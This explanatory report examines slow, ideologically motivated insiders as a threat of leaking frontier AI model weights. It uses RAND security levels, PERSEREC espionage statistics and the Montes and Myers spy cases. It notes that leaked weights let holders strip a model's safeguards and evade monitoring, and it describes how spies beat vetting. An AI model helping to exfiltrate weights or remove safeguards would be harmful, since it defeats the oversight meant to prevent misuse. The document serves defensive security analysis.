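# Slow, ideologically motivated insiders and the leaking of AI model weights

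## What is a slow, ideologically motivated insider, and what could one leak from an AI lab?

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organization's systems, premises or information. This includes employees, contractors, and the staff of cloud suppliers and partner companies that run or maintain the same systems. Nearly all of them use their access honestly. A slow, ideologically motivated insider is a rare exception who betrays secrets mainly out of belief or sympathy rather than for money, and who holds a position of trust for years before or while doing so. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, is a standard example. Cuba recruited her because of her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied for well over a decade. RAND (2024), an American research organization, lists her case in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how thieves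 might take AI companies' most valuable files and how the companies could stop them.

### What the weights are and who can reach them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function. A company trains the model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The finished weights contain most of what the company has paid for, and they are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. RAND notes that models with only four bits per weight still perform decently. At that precision, the same model takes up half a terabyte and would fit on a good laptop.

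Companies that train models at or near the highest capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier labs. Most of their customers have no access to the weights. They send text to the lab's servers and get text back, and the lab can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Some of those refusals are important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

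Whoever holds the weights escapes all of this and can run the model with nobody watching, retrain it and strip out the safeguards. RAND names only two things a thief would still need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the function, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. Most of the money goes into training, which a thief doesn't have to pay for. RAND quoted training estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though newer models have long overtaken both.

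Someone who only wants good answers would gain little from leaked weights beyond what a subscription offers. The main beneficiaries would be people the lab would turn away, people who need to hide their requests from the lab, and governments or rivals that want to build on a model without paying to train it. A leak is also permanent, since no one can recall a file once copies are circulating. In 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had already leaked beyond recovery.

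Know-how, such as a better training method, is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares it with model weights. Stolen weights work at once, with no further research, but they provide only one model. A stolen method takes computing power and skilled engineers to exploit, but it can improve every model the recipient trains afterward. Some methods are also short enough to explain in conversation, whereas weights are far too large to pass on from memory.

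The number of people who can reach a model's weights depends on how the lab works. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own engineers, researchers and suppliers. Most of these people do not need to read the full weights, but many existing workflows let them do so, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model). The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the lab limits access to a few tens of people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Under RAND's own benchmark for stopping insiders,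 only 20 people could copy the weights.

Security can be looser in practice. In *Security*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI on protecting weights and data centers, the speaker said that some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected the habit to fade. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI who described a single repository that held most of the company's code, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the model weights and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls. If so, an ordinary engineer there could have learned a great deal about how OpenAI builds models without being able to copy one.

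### Four kinds of insider

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who make mistakes or have poor security habits. Insiders who pass material on deliberately fall into four types, according to what they want and who ends up with the material.

| Type | Who receives the material | What the insider wants |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | A foreign state, or an organization that serves a cause, in secret | To help that state or cause, sometimes for pay as well |
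| Public leaker | The press or the public | To expose something, or to put it in everyone's hands |
| Whistleblower | A regulator, a board or another protected recipient | To report suspected wrongdoing so that someone can stop it |
| Thief | A competitor, a buyer or the insider's own new company | Money or a better job |

Whistleblowing differs from the other three activities, though it can look similar to a security team that notices documents leaving the building. A whistleblower tries to bring a suspected wrong to somebody with the authority to act on it. That takes evidence, such as memos or test results, and it is hard to think of a complaint that would require the weights themselves. An employee who sends a model to a stranger is doing far more than reporting a wrong, whatever their grievance.

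Actual cases do not always fit in one row. Radauskas (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 researchers over sensitive data sharing*, reported that the company had dismissed three researchers after an investigation into data that went to an AI safety nonprofit. A nonprofit is not a foreign intelligence service, a newspaper or a regulator. Whether such a disclosure is closer to whistleblowing or to leaking depends on what the data were and why the researchers shared them.

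Employees may also be deceived about who is receiving a leak. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service does not have to identify itself to the employee it approaches. It can pose as anyone and fit its story to the employee's convictions, talking about transparency to someone who thinks the lab should be more open, or about a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. An employee who believes the story may feel like a campaigner or a public leaker while in effect spying, so a lab cannot tell from an employee's sincerity where a file will end up.

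### Why motives mix

The usual scheme for explaining espionage is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney and Irvin (2016), a psychiatrist and a CIA veteran, trace it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Money covers both greed and needs such as a relative's medical bills. Ideology means a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Coercion is mostly blackmail. Charney and Irvin consider it the least reliable way to recruit, because the victim does only what is necessary and looks for a way out. Levchenko used "ego" to mean a taste for challenge and adventure.

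MICE is easy to remember but not much use for prediction. Its categories are so broad that an investigator may be tempted to pick one and bend the facts to fit it, and it came from common sense rather than research. Charney and Irvin add that ego could include both money and ideology, since people use both to express what they think of themselves. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center, tried to improve on MICE by building a database of Americans who had spied against their country since the Second World War. In its 1992 report, based on 120 cases, PERSEREC kept money, ideology and coercion but split ego into three: disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation (the wish to please another person), and thrills or self-importance.

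An insider can fit more than one of the six categories. Michael Walker, a US Navy seaman who joined his father's Soviet spy ring, testified that he did it "for the money and to please my father." Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he acted purely for money, but people who knew him suspected he had other motives too. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charges are true, both loyalty to his country and hope of a better job would fit the reported facts.

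Charney and Irvin warn that an ideology may be the real reason for a betrayal or only a way of rationalizing it afterward. A workable test is whether the person would have acted without the money or the threat. The Cambridge Five, the British officials whom the Soviet Union recruited at university, probably pass, since Charney and Irvin describe their motive as largely, though not exclusively, a utopian belief in communism. The test is difficult to apply to most other spies, because what outsiders know comes from the ones who got caught, often through interviews in prison. Prisoners have some reason to say they acted on principle rather than because they were in debt.

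### Two meanings of "slow"

Montes was slow in that she kept her job and steadily leaked new secrets as she gained access to them. An insider can also be slow by holding a position of trust for years and then acting once. The most deliberate version is the planted employee, whom a foreign service trains before they apply for the job. RAND gives Kim Philby, one of the Cambridge Five, and Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, as examples. Both went on to leak repeatedly, so one insider can be slow in both ways.

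Planting an insider is expensive and probably not the usual route. Project Slammer, a US government study that began with long interviews of 30 imprisoned spies, found that they usually had not considered espionage until after they were in a position of trust, as Charney and Irvin recount. A long wait before a single act is therefore not necessarily planned. Someone may work loyally at a lab for five years, come to believe that the company is doing something terrible, and copy a file the following week. That person's record would look the same as a sleeper's. Even a thorough background check at hiring would have found no intention to leak, because the person had not yet formed one.

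### How much protection an insider calls for

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in full. A system at SL1 can probably stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 is meant to stop a capable professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and no prior access to the company. SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, the scale of a cybercrime syndicate. It should also stop insiders, who have much less money and skill but begin with access. SL4 addresses the standard operations of leading state services, on the order of 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 addresses the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND judged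 in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

Placing insiders at SL3 makes sense for a person who acts alone. It is less convincing for an ideologically motivated insider backed by a foreign intelligence service, because the attackers at SL4 and SL5 include human intelligence specialists, who recruit and run people like Montes. Such an insider has both a state's resources and an employee's access. The levels also rest more on expert judgment than on counts of incidents. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialized in insider threats. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their answers varied widely on how feasible it is to steal weights by recruiting or planting people.

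Ideologically motivated insiders are harder to screen for in one respect, because much personnel screening looks for debts and unexplained wealth, and a spy who takes no money may show neither. Charney and Irvin explain that personality screening also fails, rejecting people who would never have spied and passing others who later do. This suggests that a committed, patient insider would be among the most dangerous people a lab could employ. But government spies have mostly passed on facts and documents, which they could remember or photograph a few at a time, and there were always new ones to take. A weight file is far too big to remember, so it has to leave over a network or on a drive, where the lab has a chance to notice it. A thief also needs only one complete copy until the next model comes out. The patience that served Montes so well might not help an insider steal weights, or it might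 be how they become one of the 20 people who can copy them.

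## How often do insiders act from belief, and how long do they last?

The best public evidence comes from PERSEREC's database of spies, which it has kept expanding since its 1992 report. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers the 209 Americans in the database by then. Coders used press reports, court papers, books and other written sources, and did not interview the spies. Most of the 209 went to prison, but the database also includes people who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear.

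Herbig divided the 209 spies into three groups by the year they began spying, because the decision to spy depends partly on the circumstances of the time. Coders chose a main motive for each person, either the only one or the strongest of several. Herbig calls this a subjective judgment, and for some spies the only evidence is what they said after an arrest.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
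|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive was money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive was divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received no payment (where known) | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Money is still the most common main motive, but among people who began since 1990 it leads divided loyalties by only 25 to 24. These groups are so small that a few new cases can change the result. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) examined 37 people who had begun since 1990. Among those with a single motive, 57% had acted from divided loyalties and only one person had acted for money. By 2017 PERSEREC had added 30 people to the group, and the same comparison was nine to seven.

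### How much of this is belief?

"Divided loyalties" covers anyone who puts another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it includes rather different people. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who grew up in British Palestine, let an Israeli official photograph secret documents because he wanted to help Israel. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife because they admired its revolution. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) explains that the coders put attachment to a homeland and commitment to a cause in one category because they could not separate the two.

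The share who acted on an ideology is therefore probably well below 35%. In Herbig's 2008 report, 14% of those who began spying before 1980 were committed to communism, as were 4% of those who began in the 1980s and 14% of those who began later. The last figure represents five people, all of whom spied for Cuba or North Korea. The database also includes other ideologies, since a few Americans passed secrets to Al Qaeda or tried to. But ties to a country of origin probably explain much of the rest. Of the 30 people since 1990 whose motives included divided loyalties, Herbig lists 17 as naturalized citizens. Herbig and Wiskoff stress that foreign ties are common in the United States and do not make a person less trustworthy, though recruiters may be more likely to target people who have them.

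Some of the increase since the 1980s also comes from a change in what PERSEREC counts. Classic espionage, meaning passing defense secrets to a foreign government, made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s but 78% of those that began later. The other later cases include leaks to the press, illegal exports, theft of trade secrets and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties to this broader count, to easier travel and communication, which help people keep up foreign ties, and to a larger share of sensitive jobs held by people with such ties.

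Two-thirds of recent spies received no payment, but that doesn't show they spied on principle. Across all three periods, Herbig found that 46 of the 94 unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything, and many of those had hoped for money. Another 24 sought no payment because they were acting from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. They make up a quarter of the unpaid spies and about 14% of the 172 people whose payment is known. The remaining 24 had other reasons or never got their money. Herbig and Wiskoff describe earlier cases, including a man who traded documents for news of his wife in Vietnam and another whom a foreign service blackmailed.

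Together, these figures suggest that perhaps one known American spy in seven acted on a political ideology or spied unpaid out of loyalty, and that about one in three recent spies put another country or cause first. The lower figure is the better guide to an AI lab employee who comes to believe that a model should belong to everyone, or that the company is a danger to the world, because that person may have no foreign government in mind.

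### Who started it, and who got away with it

Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the 66 spies since 1990 for whom Herbig had this information. Of the 66, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited, 59% of them by a foreign intelligence service and 41% by family or friends. A lab that trained its staff only to recognize approaches from strangers would be preparing for the less common route.

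Recruits have succeeded more often than volunteers, however. In the 150 cases that Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 94% of recruits (51 of 54) passed information, compared with 62% of volunteers. Foreign services choose people with good access and train them, whereas volunteers often walked into an embassy that the FBI was watching.

People who acted from loyalty were also more likely to succeed than people who acted for money. In Herbig and Wiskoff's tables, the authorities stopped only two of the 33 people with divided loyalties among their motives before they passed anything, compared with 34 of the 104 with money among their motives. Age and access might explain this difference, rather than conviction. The median age was 24 for those who failed and 34 for those who succeeded, and three-quarters of the failed attempts date from the 1980s, when a run of young servicemen tried to sell secrets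 with very little idea of how to go about it. Still, a lab deals with the people who get material out, and belief is more common among them than among all those who try.

### Are long careers disappearing?

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% to 26% and then to 18%. Herbig calls this trend heartening, but it may be an artifact of the data. The database includes only spies who have been found out, and the most recent spies have had the least time to be found out. A careful insider who began in 2008 could still have been spying undetected when the count ended in 2015. Anyone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by then, even if nobody had caught them.

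We can check how much this matters by comparing editions of the database. In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff reported that 9 of the 64 people who began spying in the 1980s (14%) had spied for five years or more. By 2017, the figures for the same decade were 19 of 74 (26%), because more of its spies had been discovered. Herbig's names and dates include nine people who began in the 1980s but whose cases emerged too late for the earlier analysis. Each had begun at least 16 years before their case emerged. Five had worked for Cuba, including Ana Montes and both of the Myerses.

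The people who began spying in the 1990s show the same pattern. Herbig and Wiskoff knew of 20, only one of whom had lasted five years. Herbig lists 28, eight of whom were arrested at least five years after their first offense. The two measures differ a little, because time to arrest can be much longer than time spent spying. Kadish, for example, stopped in 1985, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 2008.

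It is fairer to measure time to arrest for everyone. The dates in Herbig show that 43% of those who began before 1980 went at least five years before arrest, compared with 34% of those who began in the 1980s and 29% in the 1990s. Among the 39 people who began in 2000 or later, the share drops to roughly one in ten, so the steepest fall is among the people who had the least time to be discovered. Careers may have become somewhat shorter, but if two more people who began in the 1990s were arrested after five or more years, that decade's share would match that of the 1980s. These figures give a lab no good reason to assume that patient insiders no longer exist.

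These figures are also weaker evidence about insiders than they seem, because six of the eight people from the 1990s who went five years or more before arrest held no security clearance. Most of the six passed unclassified information, for example to Cuba or North Korea, and one relied on an accomplice who had access. They were long-serving foreign agents, but they did not hold a trusted position like Montes's. Of all 67 people who began since 1990, only 37 had a clearance when they started.

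### Does belief make them last longer?

Herbig's list gives dates and recipients but not motives, so it can't directly show how duration varied by motive. The recipient is a rough substitute. Thirteen people on the list spied for Cuba, which attracted several of the best-documented ideological spies. Nine of the 13 (about 69%) went at least five years before arrest, compared with about 30% of the other 196 people on the list.

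Belief is only one possible reason for this large difference. Twelve of the 13 were recruits, and Cuban intelligence gave at least some of them serious training. Velazquez, the friend who recruited Montes, traveled with her to Cuba, where they learned to use encrypted radio broadcasts and practiced for polygraph tests. The cases are also not independent, since the authorities arrested five of the 13 within three days in September 1998. We can conclude at most that committed people backed by a capable intelligence service often last a long time, and we can't tell from these cases how long a committed person would last alone.

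Public leakers tend to be caught sooner than people who spy for foreign services. Herbig counted seven cases since 1990 in which Americans gave information to other Americans, usually journalists, and in each case the arrest came within five years. This is probably because investigators learn of a leak when it is published, while a foreign service tries to keep it secret. A lab employee who posted a model's weights online would also alert investigators, but by then the lab could not undo the damage.

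### How rare are they?

A base rate is how common something is in a population before any test is applied. The natural population here is people with security clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff put the number of active US clearances in 2000 at roughly 3 million. From 1990 to 2015, 67 known offenders began offending, or about 2.6 a year. That is roughly 0.9 new known offenders a year for every million clearances.

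Even that rate is too high for cleared insiders, because it includes people who never held a clearance. If we count only the 37 who did, the rate falls to about one new spy a year for every 2 million cleared insiders. At the higher rate, a company with 5,000 employees would expect a new spy about once every 230 years. If a third of these spies put another country or cause first, as in the table, the company would expect one of those about once every 700 years.

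This should not reassure security managers, because the number of known offenders is a minimum. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that some identified spies remain in classified files, that the government chose not to prosecute others for fear of revealing secrets in court, and that some have never been identified. A change in prosecution policy in the mid-to-late 1970s, together with new laws, was partly responsible for a threefold increase in the cases that became public in the 1980s. The list of 209 names also omits Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American surveillance files in 2013, although Herbig discusses him.

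The number of clearances is also uncertain, because it comes from a single year and the government expanded its use of contractors after September 2001. A larger cleared population would lower the rate, which would partly offset the spies missing from the count. Nobody knows how many are missing, but if the true rate were ten times the known one, the company of 5,000 would expect a new spy about every 23 years.

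The number of people who start spying each year also understates how many are active at once, and the gap widens as insiders work more slowly and stay active longer. Someone who spies for 20 years is counted only in the first but is a danger throughout. Herbig and Wiskoff found that about six Americans a year began spying in the 1980s, while the number known to have been spying or trying to spy peaked at 35 in 1985.

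Applying any of these rates to an AI lab requires the further assumption that its staff are comparable to people with clearances. People with clearances have passed a government background investigation and know that they could spend decades in prison. Many of them also handle little that a foreign service would want. The 3 million clearances are spread across the government and its suppliers, whereas a frontier lab has a much smaller staff and a few very valuable files, so a foreign service could direct far more effort at each employee. PERSEREC's database also covers only American citizens, and labs hire from all over the world.

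The biggest difficulty is that belief does not spread at a steady rate. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the number of Americans spying for the Soviet Union grew from several dozen in the 1930s to several hundred during the Second World War, then fell sharply in the early Cold War. An average over those decades would have badly misled anyone guarding secrets in 1944. If a cause took hold among AI researchers in the same way, the rate from 1990 to 2015 would poorly predict what they would do.

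### Europe since 2008

European court cases partly check the American figures and continue past 2015. In *Espionage by Europeans* (2024), Jonsson examined espionage convictions in European NATO and EU countries from 2010 to 2021. Earlier research, he wrote, had mostly covered single cases from the English-speaking world. According to the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), the underlying study covered 62 people, 42 of whom were convicted of espionage in that period. Jonsson described the convictions as the tip of an iceberg.

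BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) describes a newer study from the same agency, which covers 70 people convicted of spying in 20 EU countries between 2008 and 2024. That is about four a year. Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Many of these people were not insiders in any useful sense, because their spying did not require a position of trust. The most common method was photography, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, and the subjects ranged from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment.

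A summary on the security website breached.company adds that people with clearances made up nearly half of the cases. It also reports that historical and cultural ties to Russia produced more ideological spies in Eastern Europe, while money and personal dissatisfaction mattered more in the West. This account is secondhand, but it fits the American pattern, in which much of what looks like ideology is attachment to a particular country. The same summary notes that the Baltic states have the most convictions, which may reflect how hard each government looks for spies.

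Long spying careers still occur in Europe too. In January 2023 a Stockholm court convicted two men of spying for Russian military intelligence. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) quotes the court's finding that the crimes lasted ten years.

### Companies and the moment of leaving

The best-known research on corporate insiders, who might seem a better comparison for an AI company's staff than government spies, has much more to offer on grievance and greed than on belief. It comes from CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collects insider cases. Herbig describes the team's 2006 comparison of espionage and computer sabotage, which found that stressful events, including punishments by the employer, made the act more likely in most cases of both crimes. The team's later guide for organizations concentrates on fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual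 property, and does not discuss espionage.

The spy figures tend to hide when insiders act. Herbig cites a 2009 PERSEREC study of organizational risk, which found that insiders often choose the moment of departure to steal from an employer or damage it, especially when they are forced out but also when they leave by choice. The study therefore treats firings and retirements as critical points for security. Herbig gives no figure for how often theft falls close to a resignation, so the finding supports extra care around departures but doesn't show how much of the risk they account for.

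Leaving a job seems to matter less among government spies. Of the 62 people in Herbig's list who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of secrets they once had access to, and two had kept documents to sell after losing access. Those 12 are about 6% of the 209 people in the list. One reason may be that a foreign service wants a spy who can keep supplying new secrets, whereas someone moving to a rival company mainly wants whatever will be useful in the next job.

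Either kind of insider might want model weights. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service would have reason to stay and copy each new model. An employee who had lost faith in the company might see the final weeks before resigning as the last chance to take anything.

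## How did committed spies in government stay hidden for decades?

Americans who spied for Cuba have tended to go undetected for a long time, and the public records of three cases are detailed enough to show how. Ana Montes worked for Cuban intelligence for more than 16 years, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers for about 30, and Victor Manuel Rocha for more than 40. None of them appears to have done it for money. Montes, Rocha and Kendall Myers each passed several government background checks while spying. These cases show what a committed insider can get past, but because they were chosen for their length, they can't be used to estimate how common such spies are.

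### Ana Montes

After Montes went to prison, a congressional committee asked the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General to examine how the government had handled her case. The resulting *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) draws on more than 250,000 pages of records and interviews with 78 current and former government employees, as well as Montes herself. Censors removed long passages before publication, including much of what the FBI knew about her and when.

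Montes became angry about American policy in Latin America as a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University between 1982 and 1984. The United States was supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in 1983 it invaded Grenada. Most of her fellow students and professors shared her view of the Contras. She later told investigators that she was not a communist but had a "moral right" to give Cuba information.

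In the summer of 1984, a fellow student who was secretly working for Cuba asked her to translate some news articles about Nicaragua for friends, a small and apparently legal favor. That December, over dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer, she agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua by working through Cuba. Three months later she made her first secret trip to Cuba, by way of Madrid and Prague.

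Montes was then a paralegal at the Justice Department. She had been eligible for top-secret material since passing an FBI check in 1980, in which sources described her as loyal and very moral. But she could read only the documents her work required, and these were narrow in scope and mostly historical. She therefore looked for a job with better access, and on September 30, 1985, she started as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the Pentagon. Montes always insisted that the move was her own idea, but during plea negotiations her lawyer told prosecutors that Cuba had steered her to the agency and helped with the application.

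At first she passed on what she learned about Nicaragua. After she took over DIA's work on Cuba in February 1993, she reported mainly on Cuba. She decided early on never to take classified documents out of the building, because guards searched bags at random and she did not want to leave a paper trail. Instead, she memorized what she read and recounted it over restaurant meals in the Washington area every two or three weeks. At that rate, she would have had more than 200 meetings between 1986 and 1998. She also assumed that the agency could trace her computer use, so she looked up only what she could justify as part of her job.

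The searches and the threat of monitoring had some effect, since the reviewers found no evidence that she ever carried classified papers out or went beyond her own subject. But that subject was Cuba, the topic the Cubans most wanted to know about.

#### The checks she passed

DIA let Montes start work on an interim clearance and opened its background investigation two days later. The investigation ended in June 1986, when she had been reading classified material for about nine months. It raised several concerns, including a falsification whose details are redacted. Officials discussed dismissing her while she was still on probation, but they could not agree whether the concerns were a security or a personnel matter, and they took no formal action.

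Someone from Montes's previous job had also suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. When an investigator asked about this, she replied that the Constitution gave her the right to criticize the government. That was true, and it would have been wrong to reject her for her opinions alone. The interview's main effect was that she learned to keep those opinions to herself at work.

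Montes's next full review came in 1991. Five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. She admitted that she had misreported an incident, apparently involving drugs, on her original application. She had dated it to 1979, but it happened in 1982, during her time at the Justice Department. The official who assessed the case wrote that she seemed to "twist the truth" to suit herself, but thought DIA was unlikely to act on a six-year-old deception. The agency renewed her clearance. The following year she requested her security file under the Privacy Act, received all the investigative material in it, and photographed the material for the Cubans.

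By 1994 Montes had also passed a polygraph (lie detector) test. DIA limited these tests to topics such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorized contact with foreigners, and one standard question was whether the person had ever spied against the United States. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, DIA kept the written results but threw away the charts after 90 days, so nobody could re-examine hers when she became a suspect. A single pass is weak evidence of how accurate polygraphs are in general, but it probably made Montes look safer than she was.

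In April 1996 a colleague reported Montes. Two months earlier, Cuban fighter jets had shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles in Florida. Montes had arranged a meeting for the day before the attack, at which American officials questioned people from a Washington think tank that had just sent retired officers on a tour of Cuba. Soon after the attack, the think tank told reporters that the US government shared the blame. The colleague believed that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated all this, with Montes's help, to influence American opinion. He had also heard that during the crisis she took a phone call at the Pentagon, became agitated and went home early.

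A DIA agent interviewed Montes in November, seven months after the report. She relaxed when she realized he was asking only about the shootdown. Other witnesses confirmed her account of the meeting, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation. The colleague had been right to suspect Montes, but the agent tested only the colleague's theory about one incident, and she could answer questions about that much more easily than a broader inquiry into whether she was a spy. DIA renewed her clearance again by March 1997 and later gave her access to several more restricted programs.

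#### How the investigation reached her

By April 1998 the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent somewhere in American intelligence, and investigators thought the agent was most likely in the CIA. An important clue was that the agent had traveled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Investigators looked for old passenger records, but the military routinely destroyed them after six months.

By the fall of 2000, the FBI had been looking for the spy for more than two years. That fall, investigators at DIA, where Montes worked, learned the basic facts of the search and, by DIA's account, identified her the same day. Her travel vouchers supported the match. The FBI rejected the idea at first and accepted it only after several contentious meetings.

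The FBI then investigated Montes for nearly a year and wanted to watch her for longer, in case she led it to other agents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DIA's director refused to wait, because Montes was due to join a team that would support the war in Afghanistan. FBI agents arrested her at work on September 21. One counterintelligence official told the Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." She pleaded guilty in March 2002 and was sentenced to 25 years in prison that October. Her plea agreement requires her to cooperate with investigators for the rest of her life.

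### What the Inspector General wanted to change

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General made 11 findings, several of them about the slow search, with recommendations for each. The reviewers counted at least 11 examples of managers' indifference delaying the sharing of information, and they also blamed rivalry between agencies and personal dislike. They proposed a permanent Pentagon organization to work on cases where investigators know there is a spy but not who it is. They found that DIA had too few investigators and struggled to keep them, partly because other agencies paid a 25% supplement. DIA also had no written procedure for inquiries like the one into Montes. The reviewers thought this might have delayed her identification, but DIA disagreed and said its investigators had sped it up.

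The review also covered hiring. The CIA and the National Security Agency gave applicants a polygraph and had psychologists, security officers and personnel staff assess them together. DIA did neither in 1985, nor when the review came out 20 years later. The Inspector General recommended both. The best argument for the polygraph was that it might deter spies from applying. The review cites four other American spies who would not have applied for a job that required one, and Montes knew in 1985 that DIA did not require one. It is much less certain that the test would have caught her, since she later passed one. A polygraph requirement might also have led her to work elsewhere in the government, because she had applied to at least three other agencies and one of them offered her a job.

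The reviewers also wanted polygraph examiners to be better trained in spotting attempts to beat the test. They urged the Pentagon to keep polygraph charts for at least 35 years, roughly the length of a government career, and to finish building a central register of everyone with access to its most restricted programs.

Apart from the register, the published recommendations have little to do with access. The reviewers praised DIA for giving vetted staff broad access to what their jobs required, and thought its warnings about monitoring might have deterred Montes from downloading files. Broad access is a reasonable policy for secrets that leave in an analyst's memory, but less so for a file that someone could take in one download.

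### Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers

Kendall Myers taught European politics in Washington, and in 1977 he also began teaching on contract at the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training center. A Cuban official who had given a talk there invited him to Cuba, and Myers visited for two weeks in December 1978. Washingtonian's *Spying for Fidel* (2009) quotes his diary of the trip, in which he called watching the evening news "a radicalizing experience" and complained about oil companies, poor medical care and American complacency about the poor.

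The Cuban official was an intelligence officer. About six months later he visited Myers and his future wife, Gwendolyn Steingraber, in South Dakota and recruited them both. According to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*, Cuba then told Myers to look for work at the State Department or the CIA. He went back to the training center, where his students included CIA staff whom he could have identified for Cuba. He received a top-secret clearance in 1985, began doing some work for the State Department's intelligence bureau in 1988, and was a full-time analyst there from 2001 until he retired in 2007. Cuba therefore waited about six years for an agent with a clearance and more than 20 for a full-time intelligence analyst.

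Like Montes, Myers usually relied on his memory, although he also took notes and brought some documents home. Gwendolyn, who worked at a bank and never held a clearance, prepared the material for their Cuban contacts. Unlike Montes, Myers read well outside his job. In his last 14 months on the job, while he was supposed to be analyzing Europe, he opened more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba, most of them secret or top secret, according to an examination of his work computer. A routine check of computer records could have picked this up, but it became public only with the criminal case.

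The couple took no pay. Cuba reimbursed them for a shortwave radio and other equipment, according to *Kendall Myers* (2026), a New York Times obituary. They spent some $350,000 on a Swedish yacht, but Kendall came from a wealthy family and had taken over his mother's apartment, so an investigator would have had an innocent explanation for the money.

Kendall Myers lied to background investigators repeatedly from at least 1983 to 2007. He got his clearance despite a conviction for negligent homicide after a 1975 car crash that killed a teenager. He did little to hide his opinions. In a public lecture in 2006, he described America's relationship with Britain as one-sided. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the State Department called him "just plain wrong" and ordered him to a meeting with his superiors. Yet a friend at the department told Washingtonian that most people there shared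 his dislike of the Bush administration, so his views did not stand out. The attention still frightened him into retiring in October 2007, a year earlier than planned, which ended the access that background checks had let him keep.

The FBI identified the couple through Cuba's own messages. It had recorded coded radio broadcasts to one of their handlers, and Washingtonian describes two from late 1996. One mentioned an agent's new home, and the Myerses moved at about that time. The other told the handler to ask about a tumor on another agent's shoulder, and medical records showed that Gwendolyn had one removed nine days later. By 2008 the FBI was almost certain who the agents were.

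In April 2009 a man working for the FBI approached Kendall on his birthday, claimed to be from Cuban intelligence and gave him a cigar. According to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Official and Wife Arrested for Serving as Illegal Agents*, the couple told him about their recruitment, their code names and how they had handed over information. The FBI arrested them that June, and both pleaded guilty in November.

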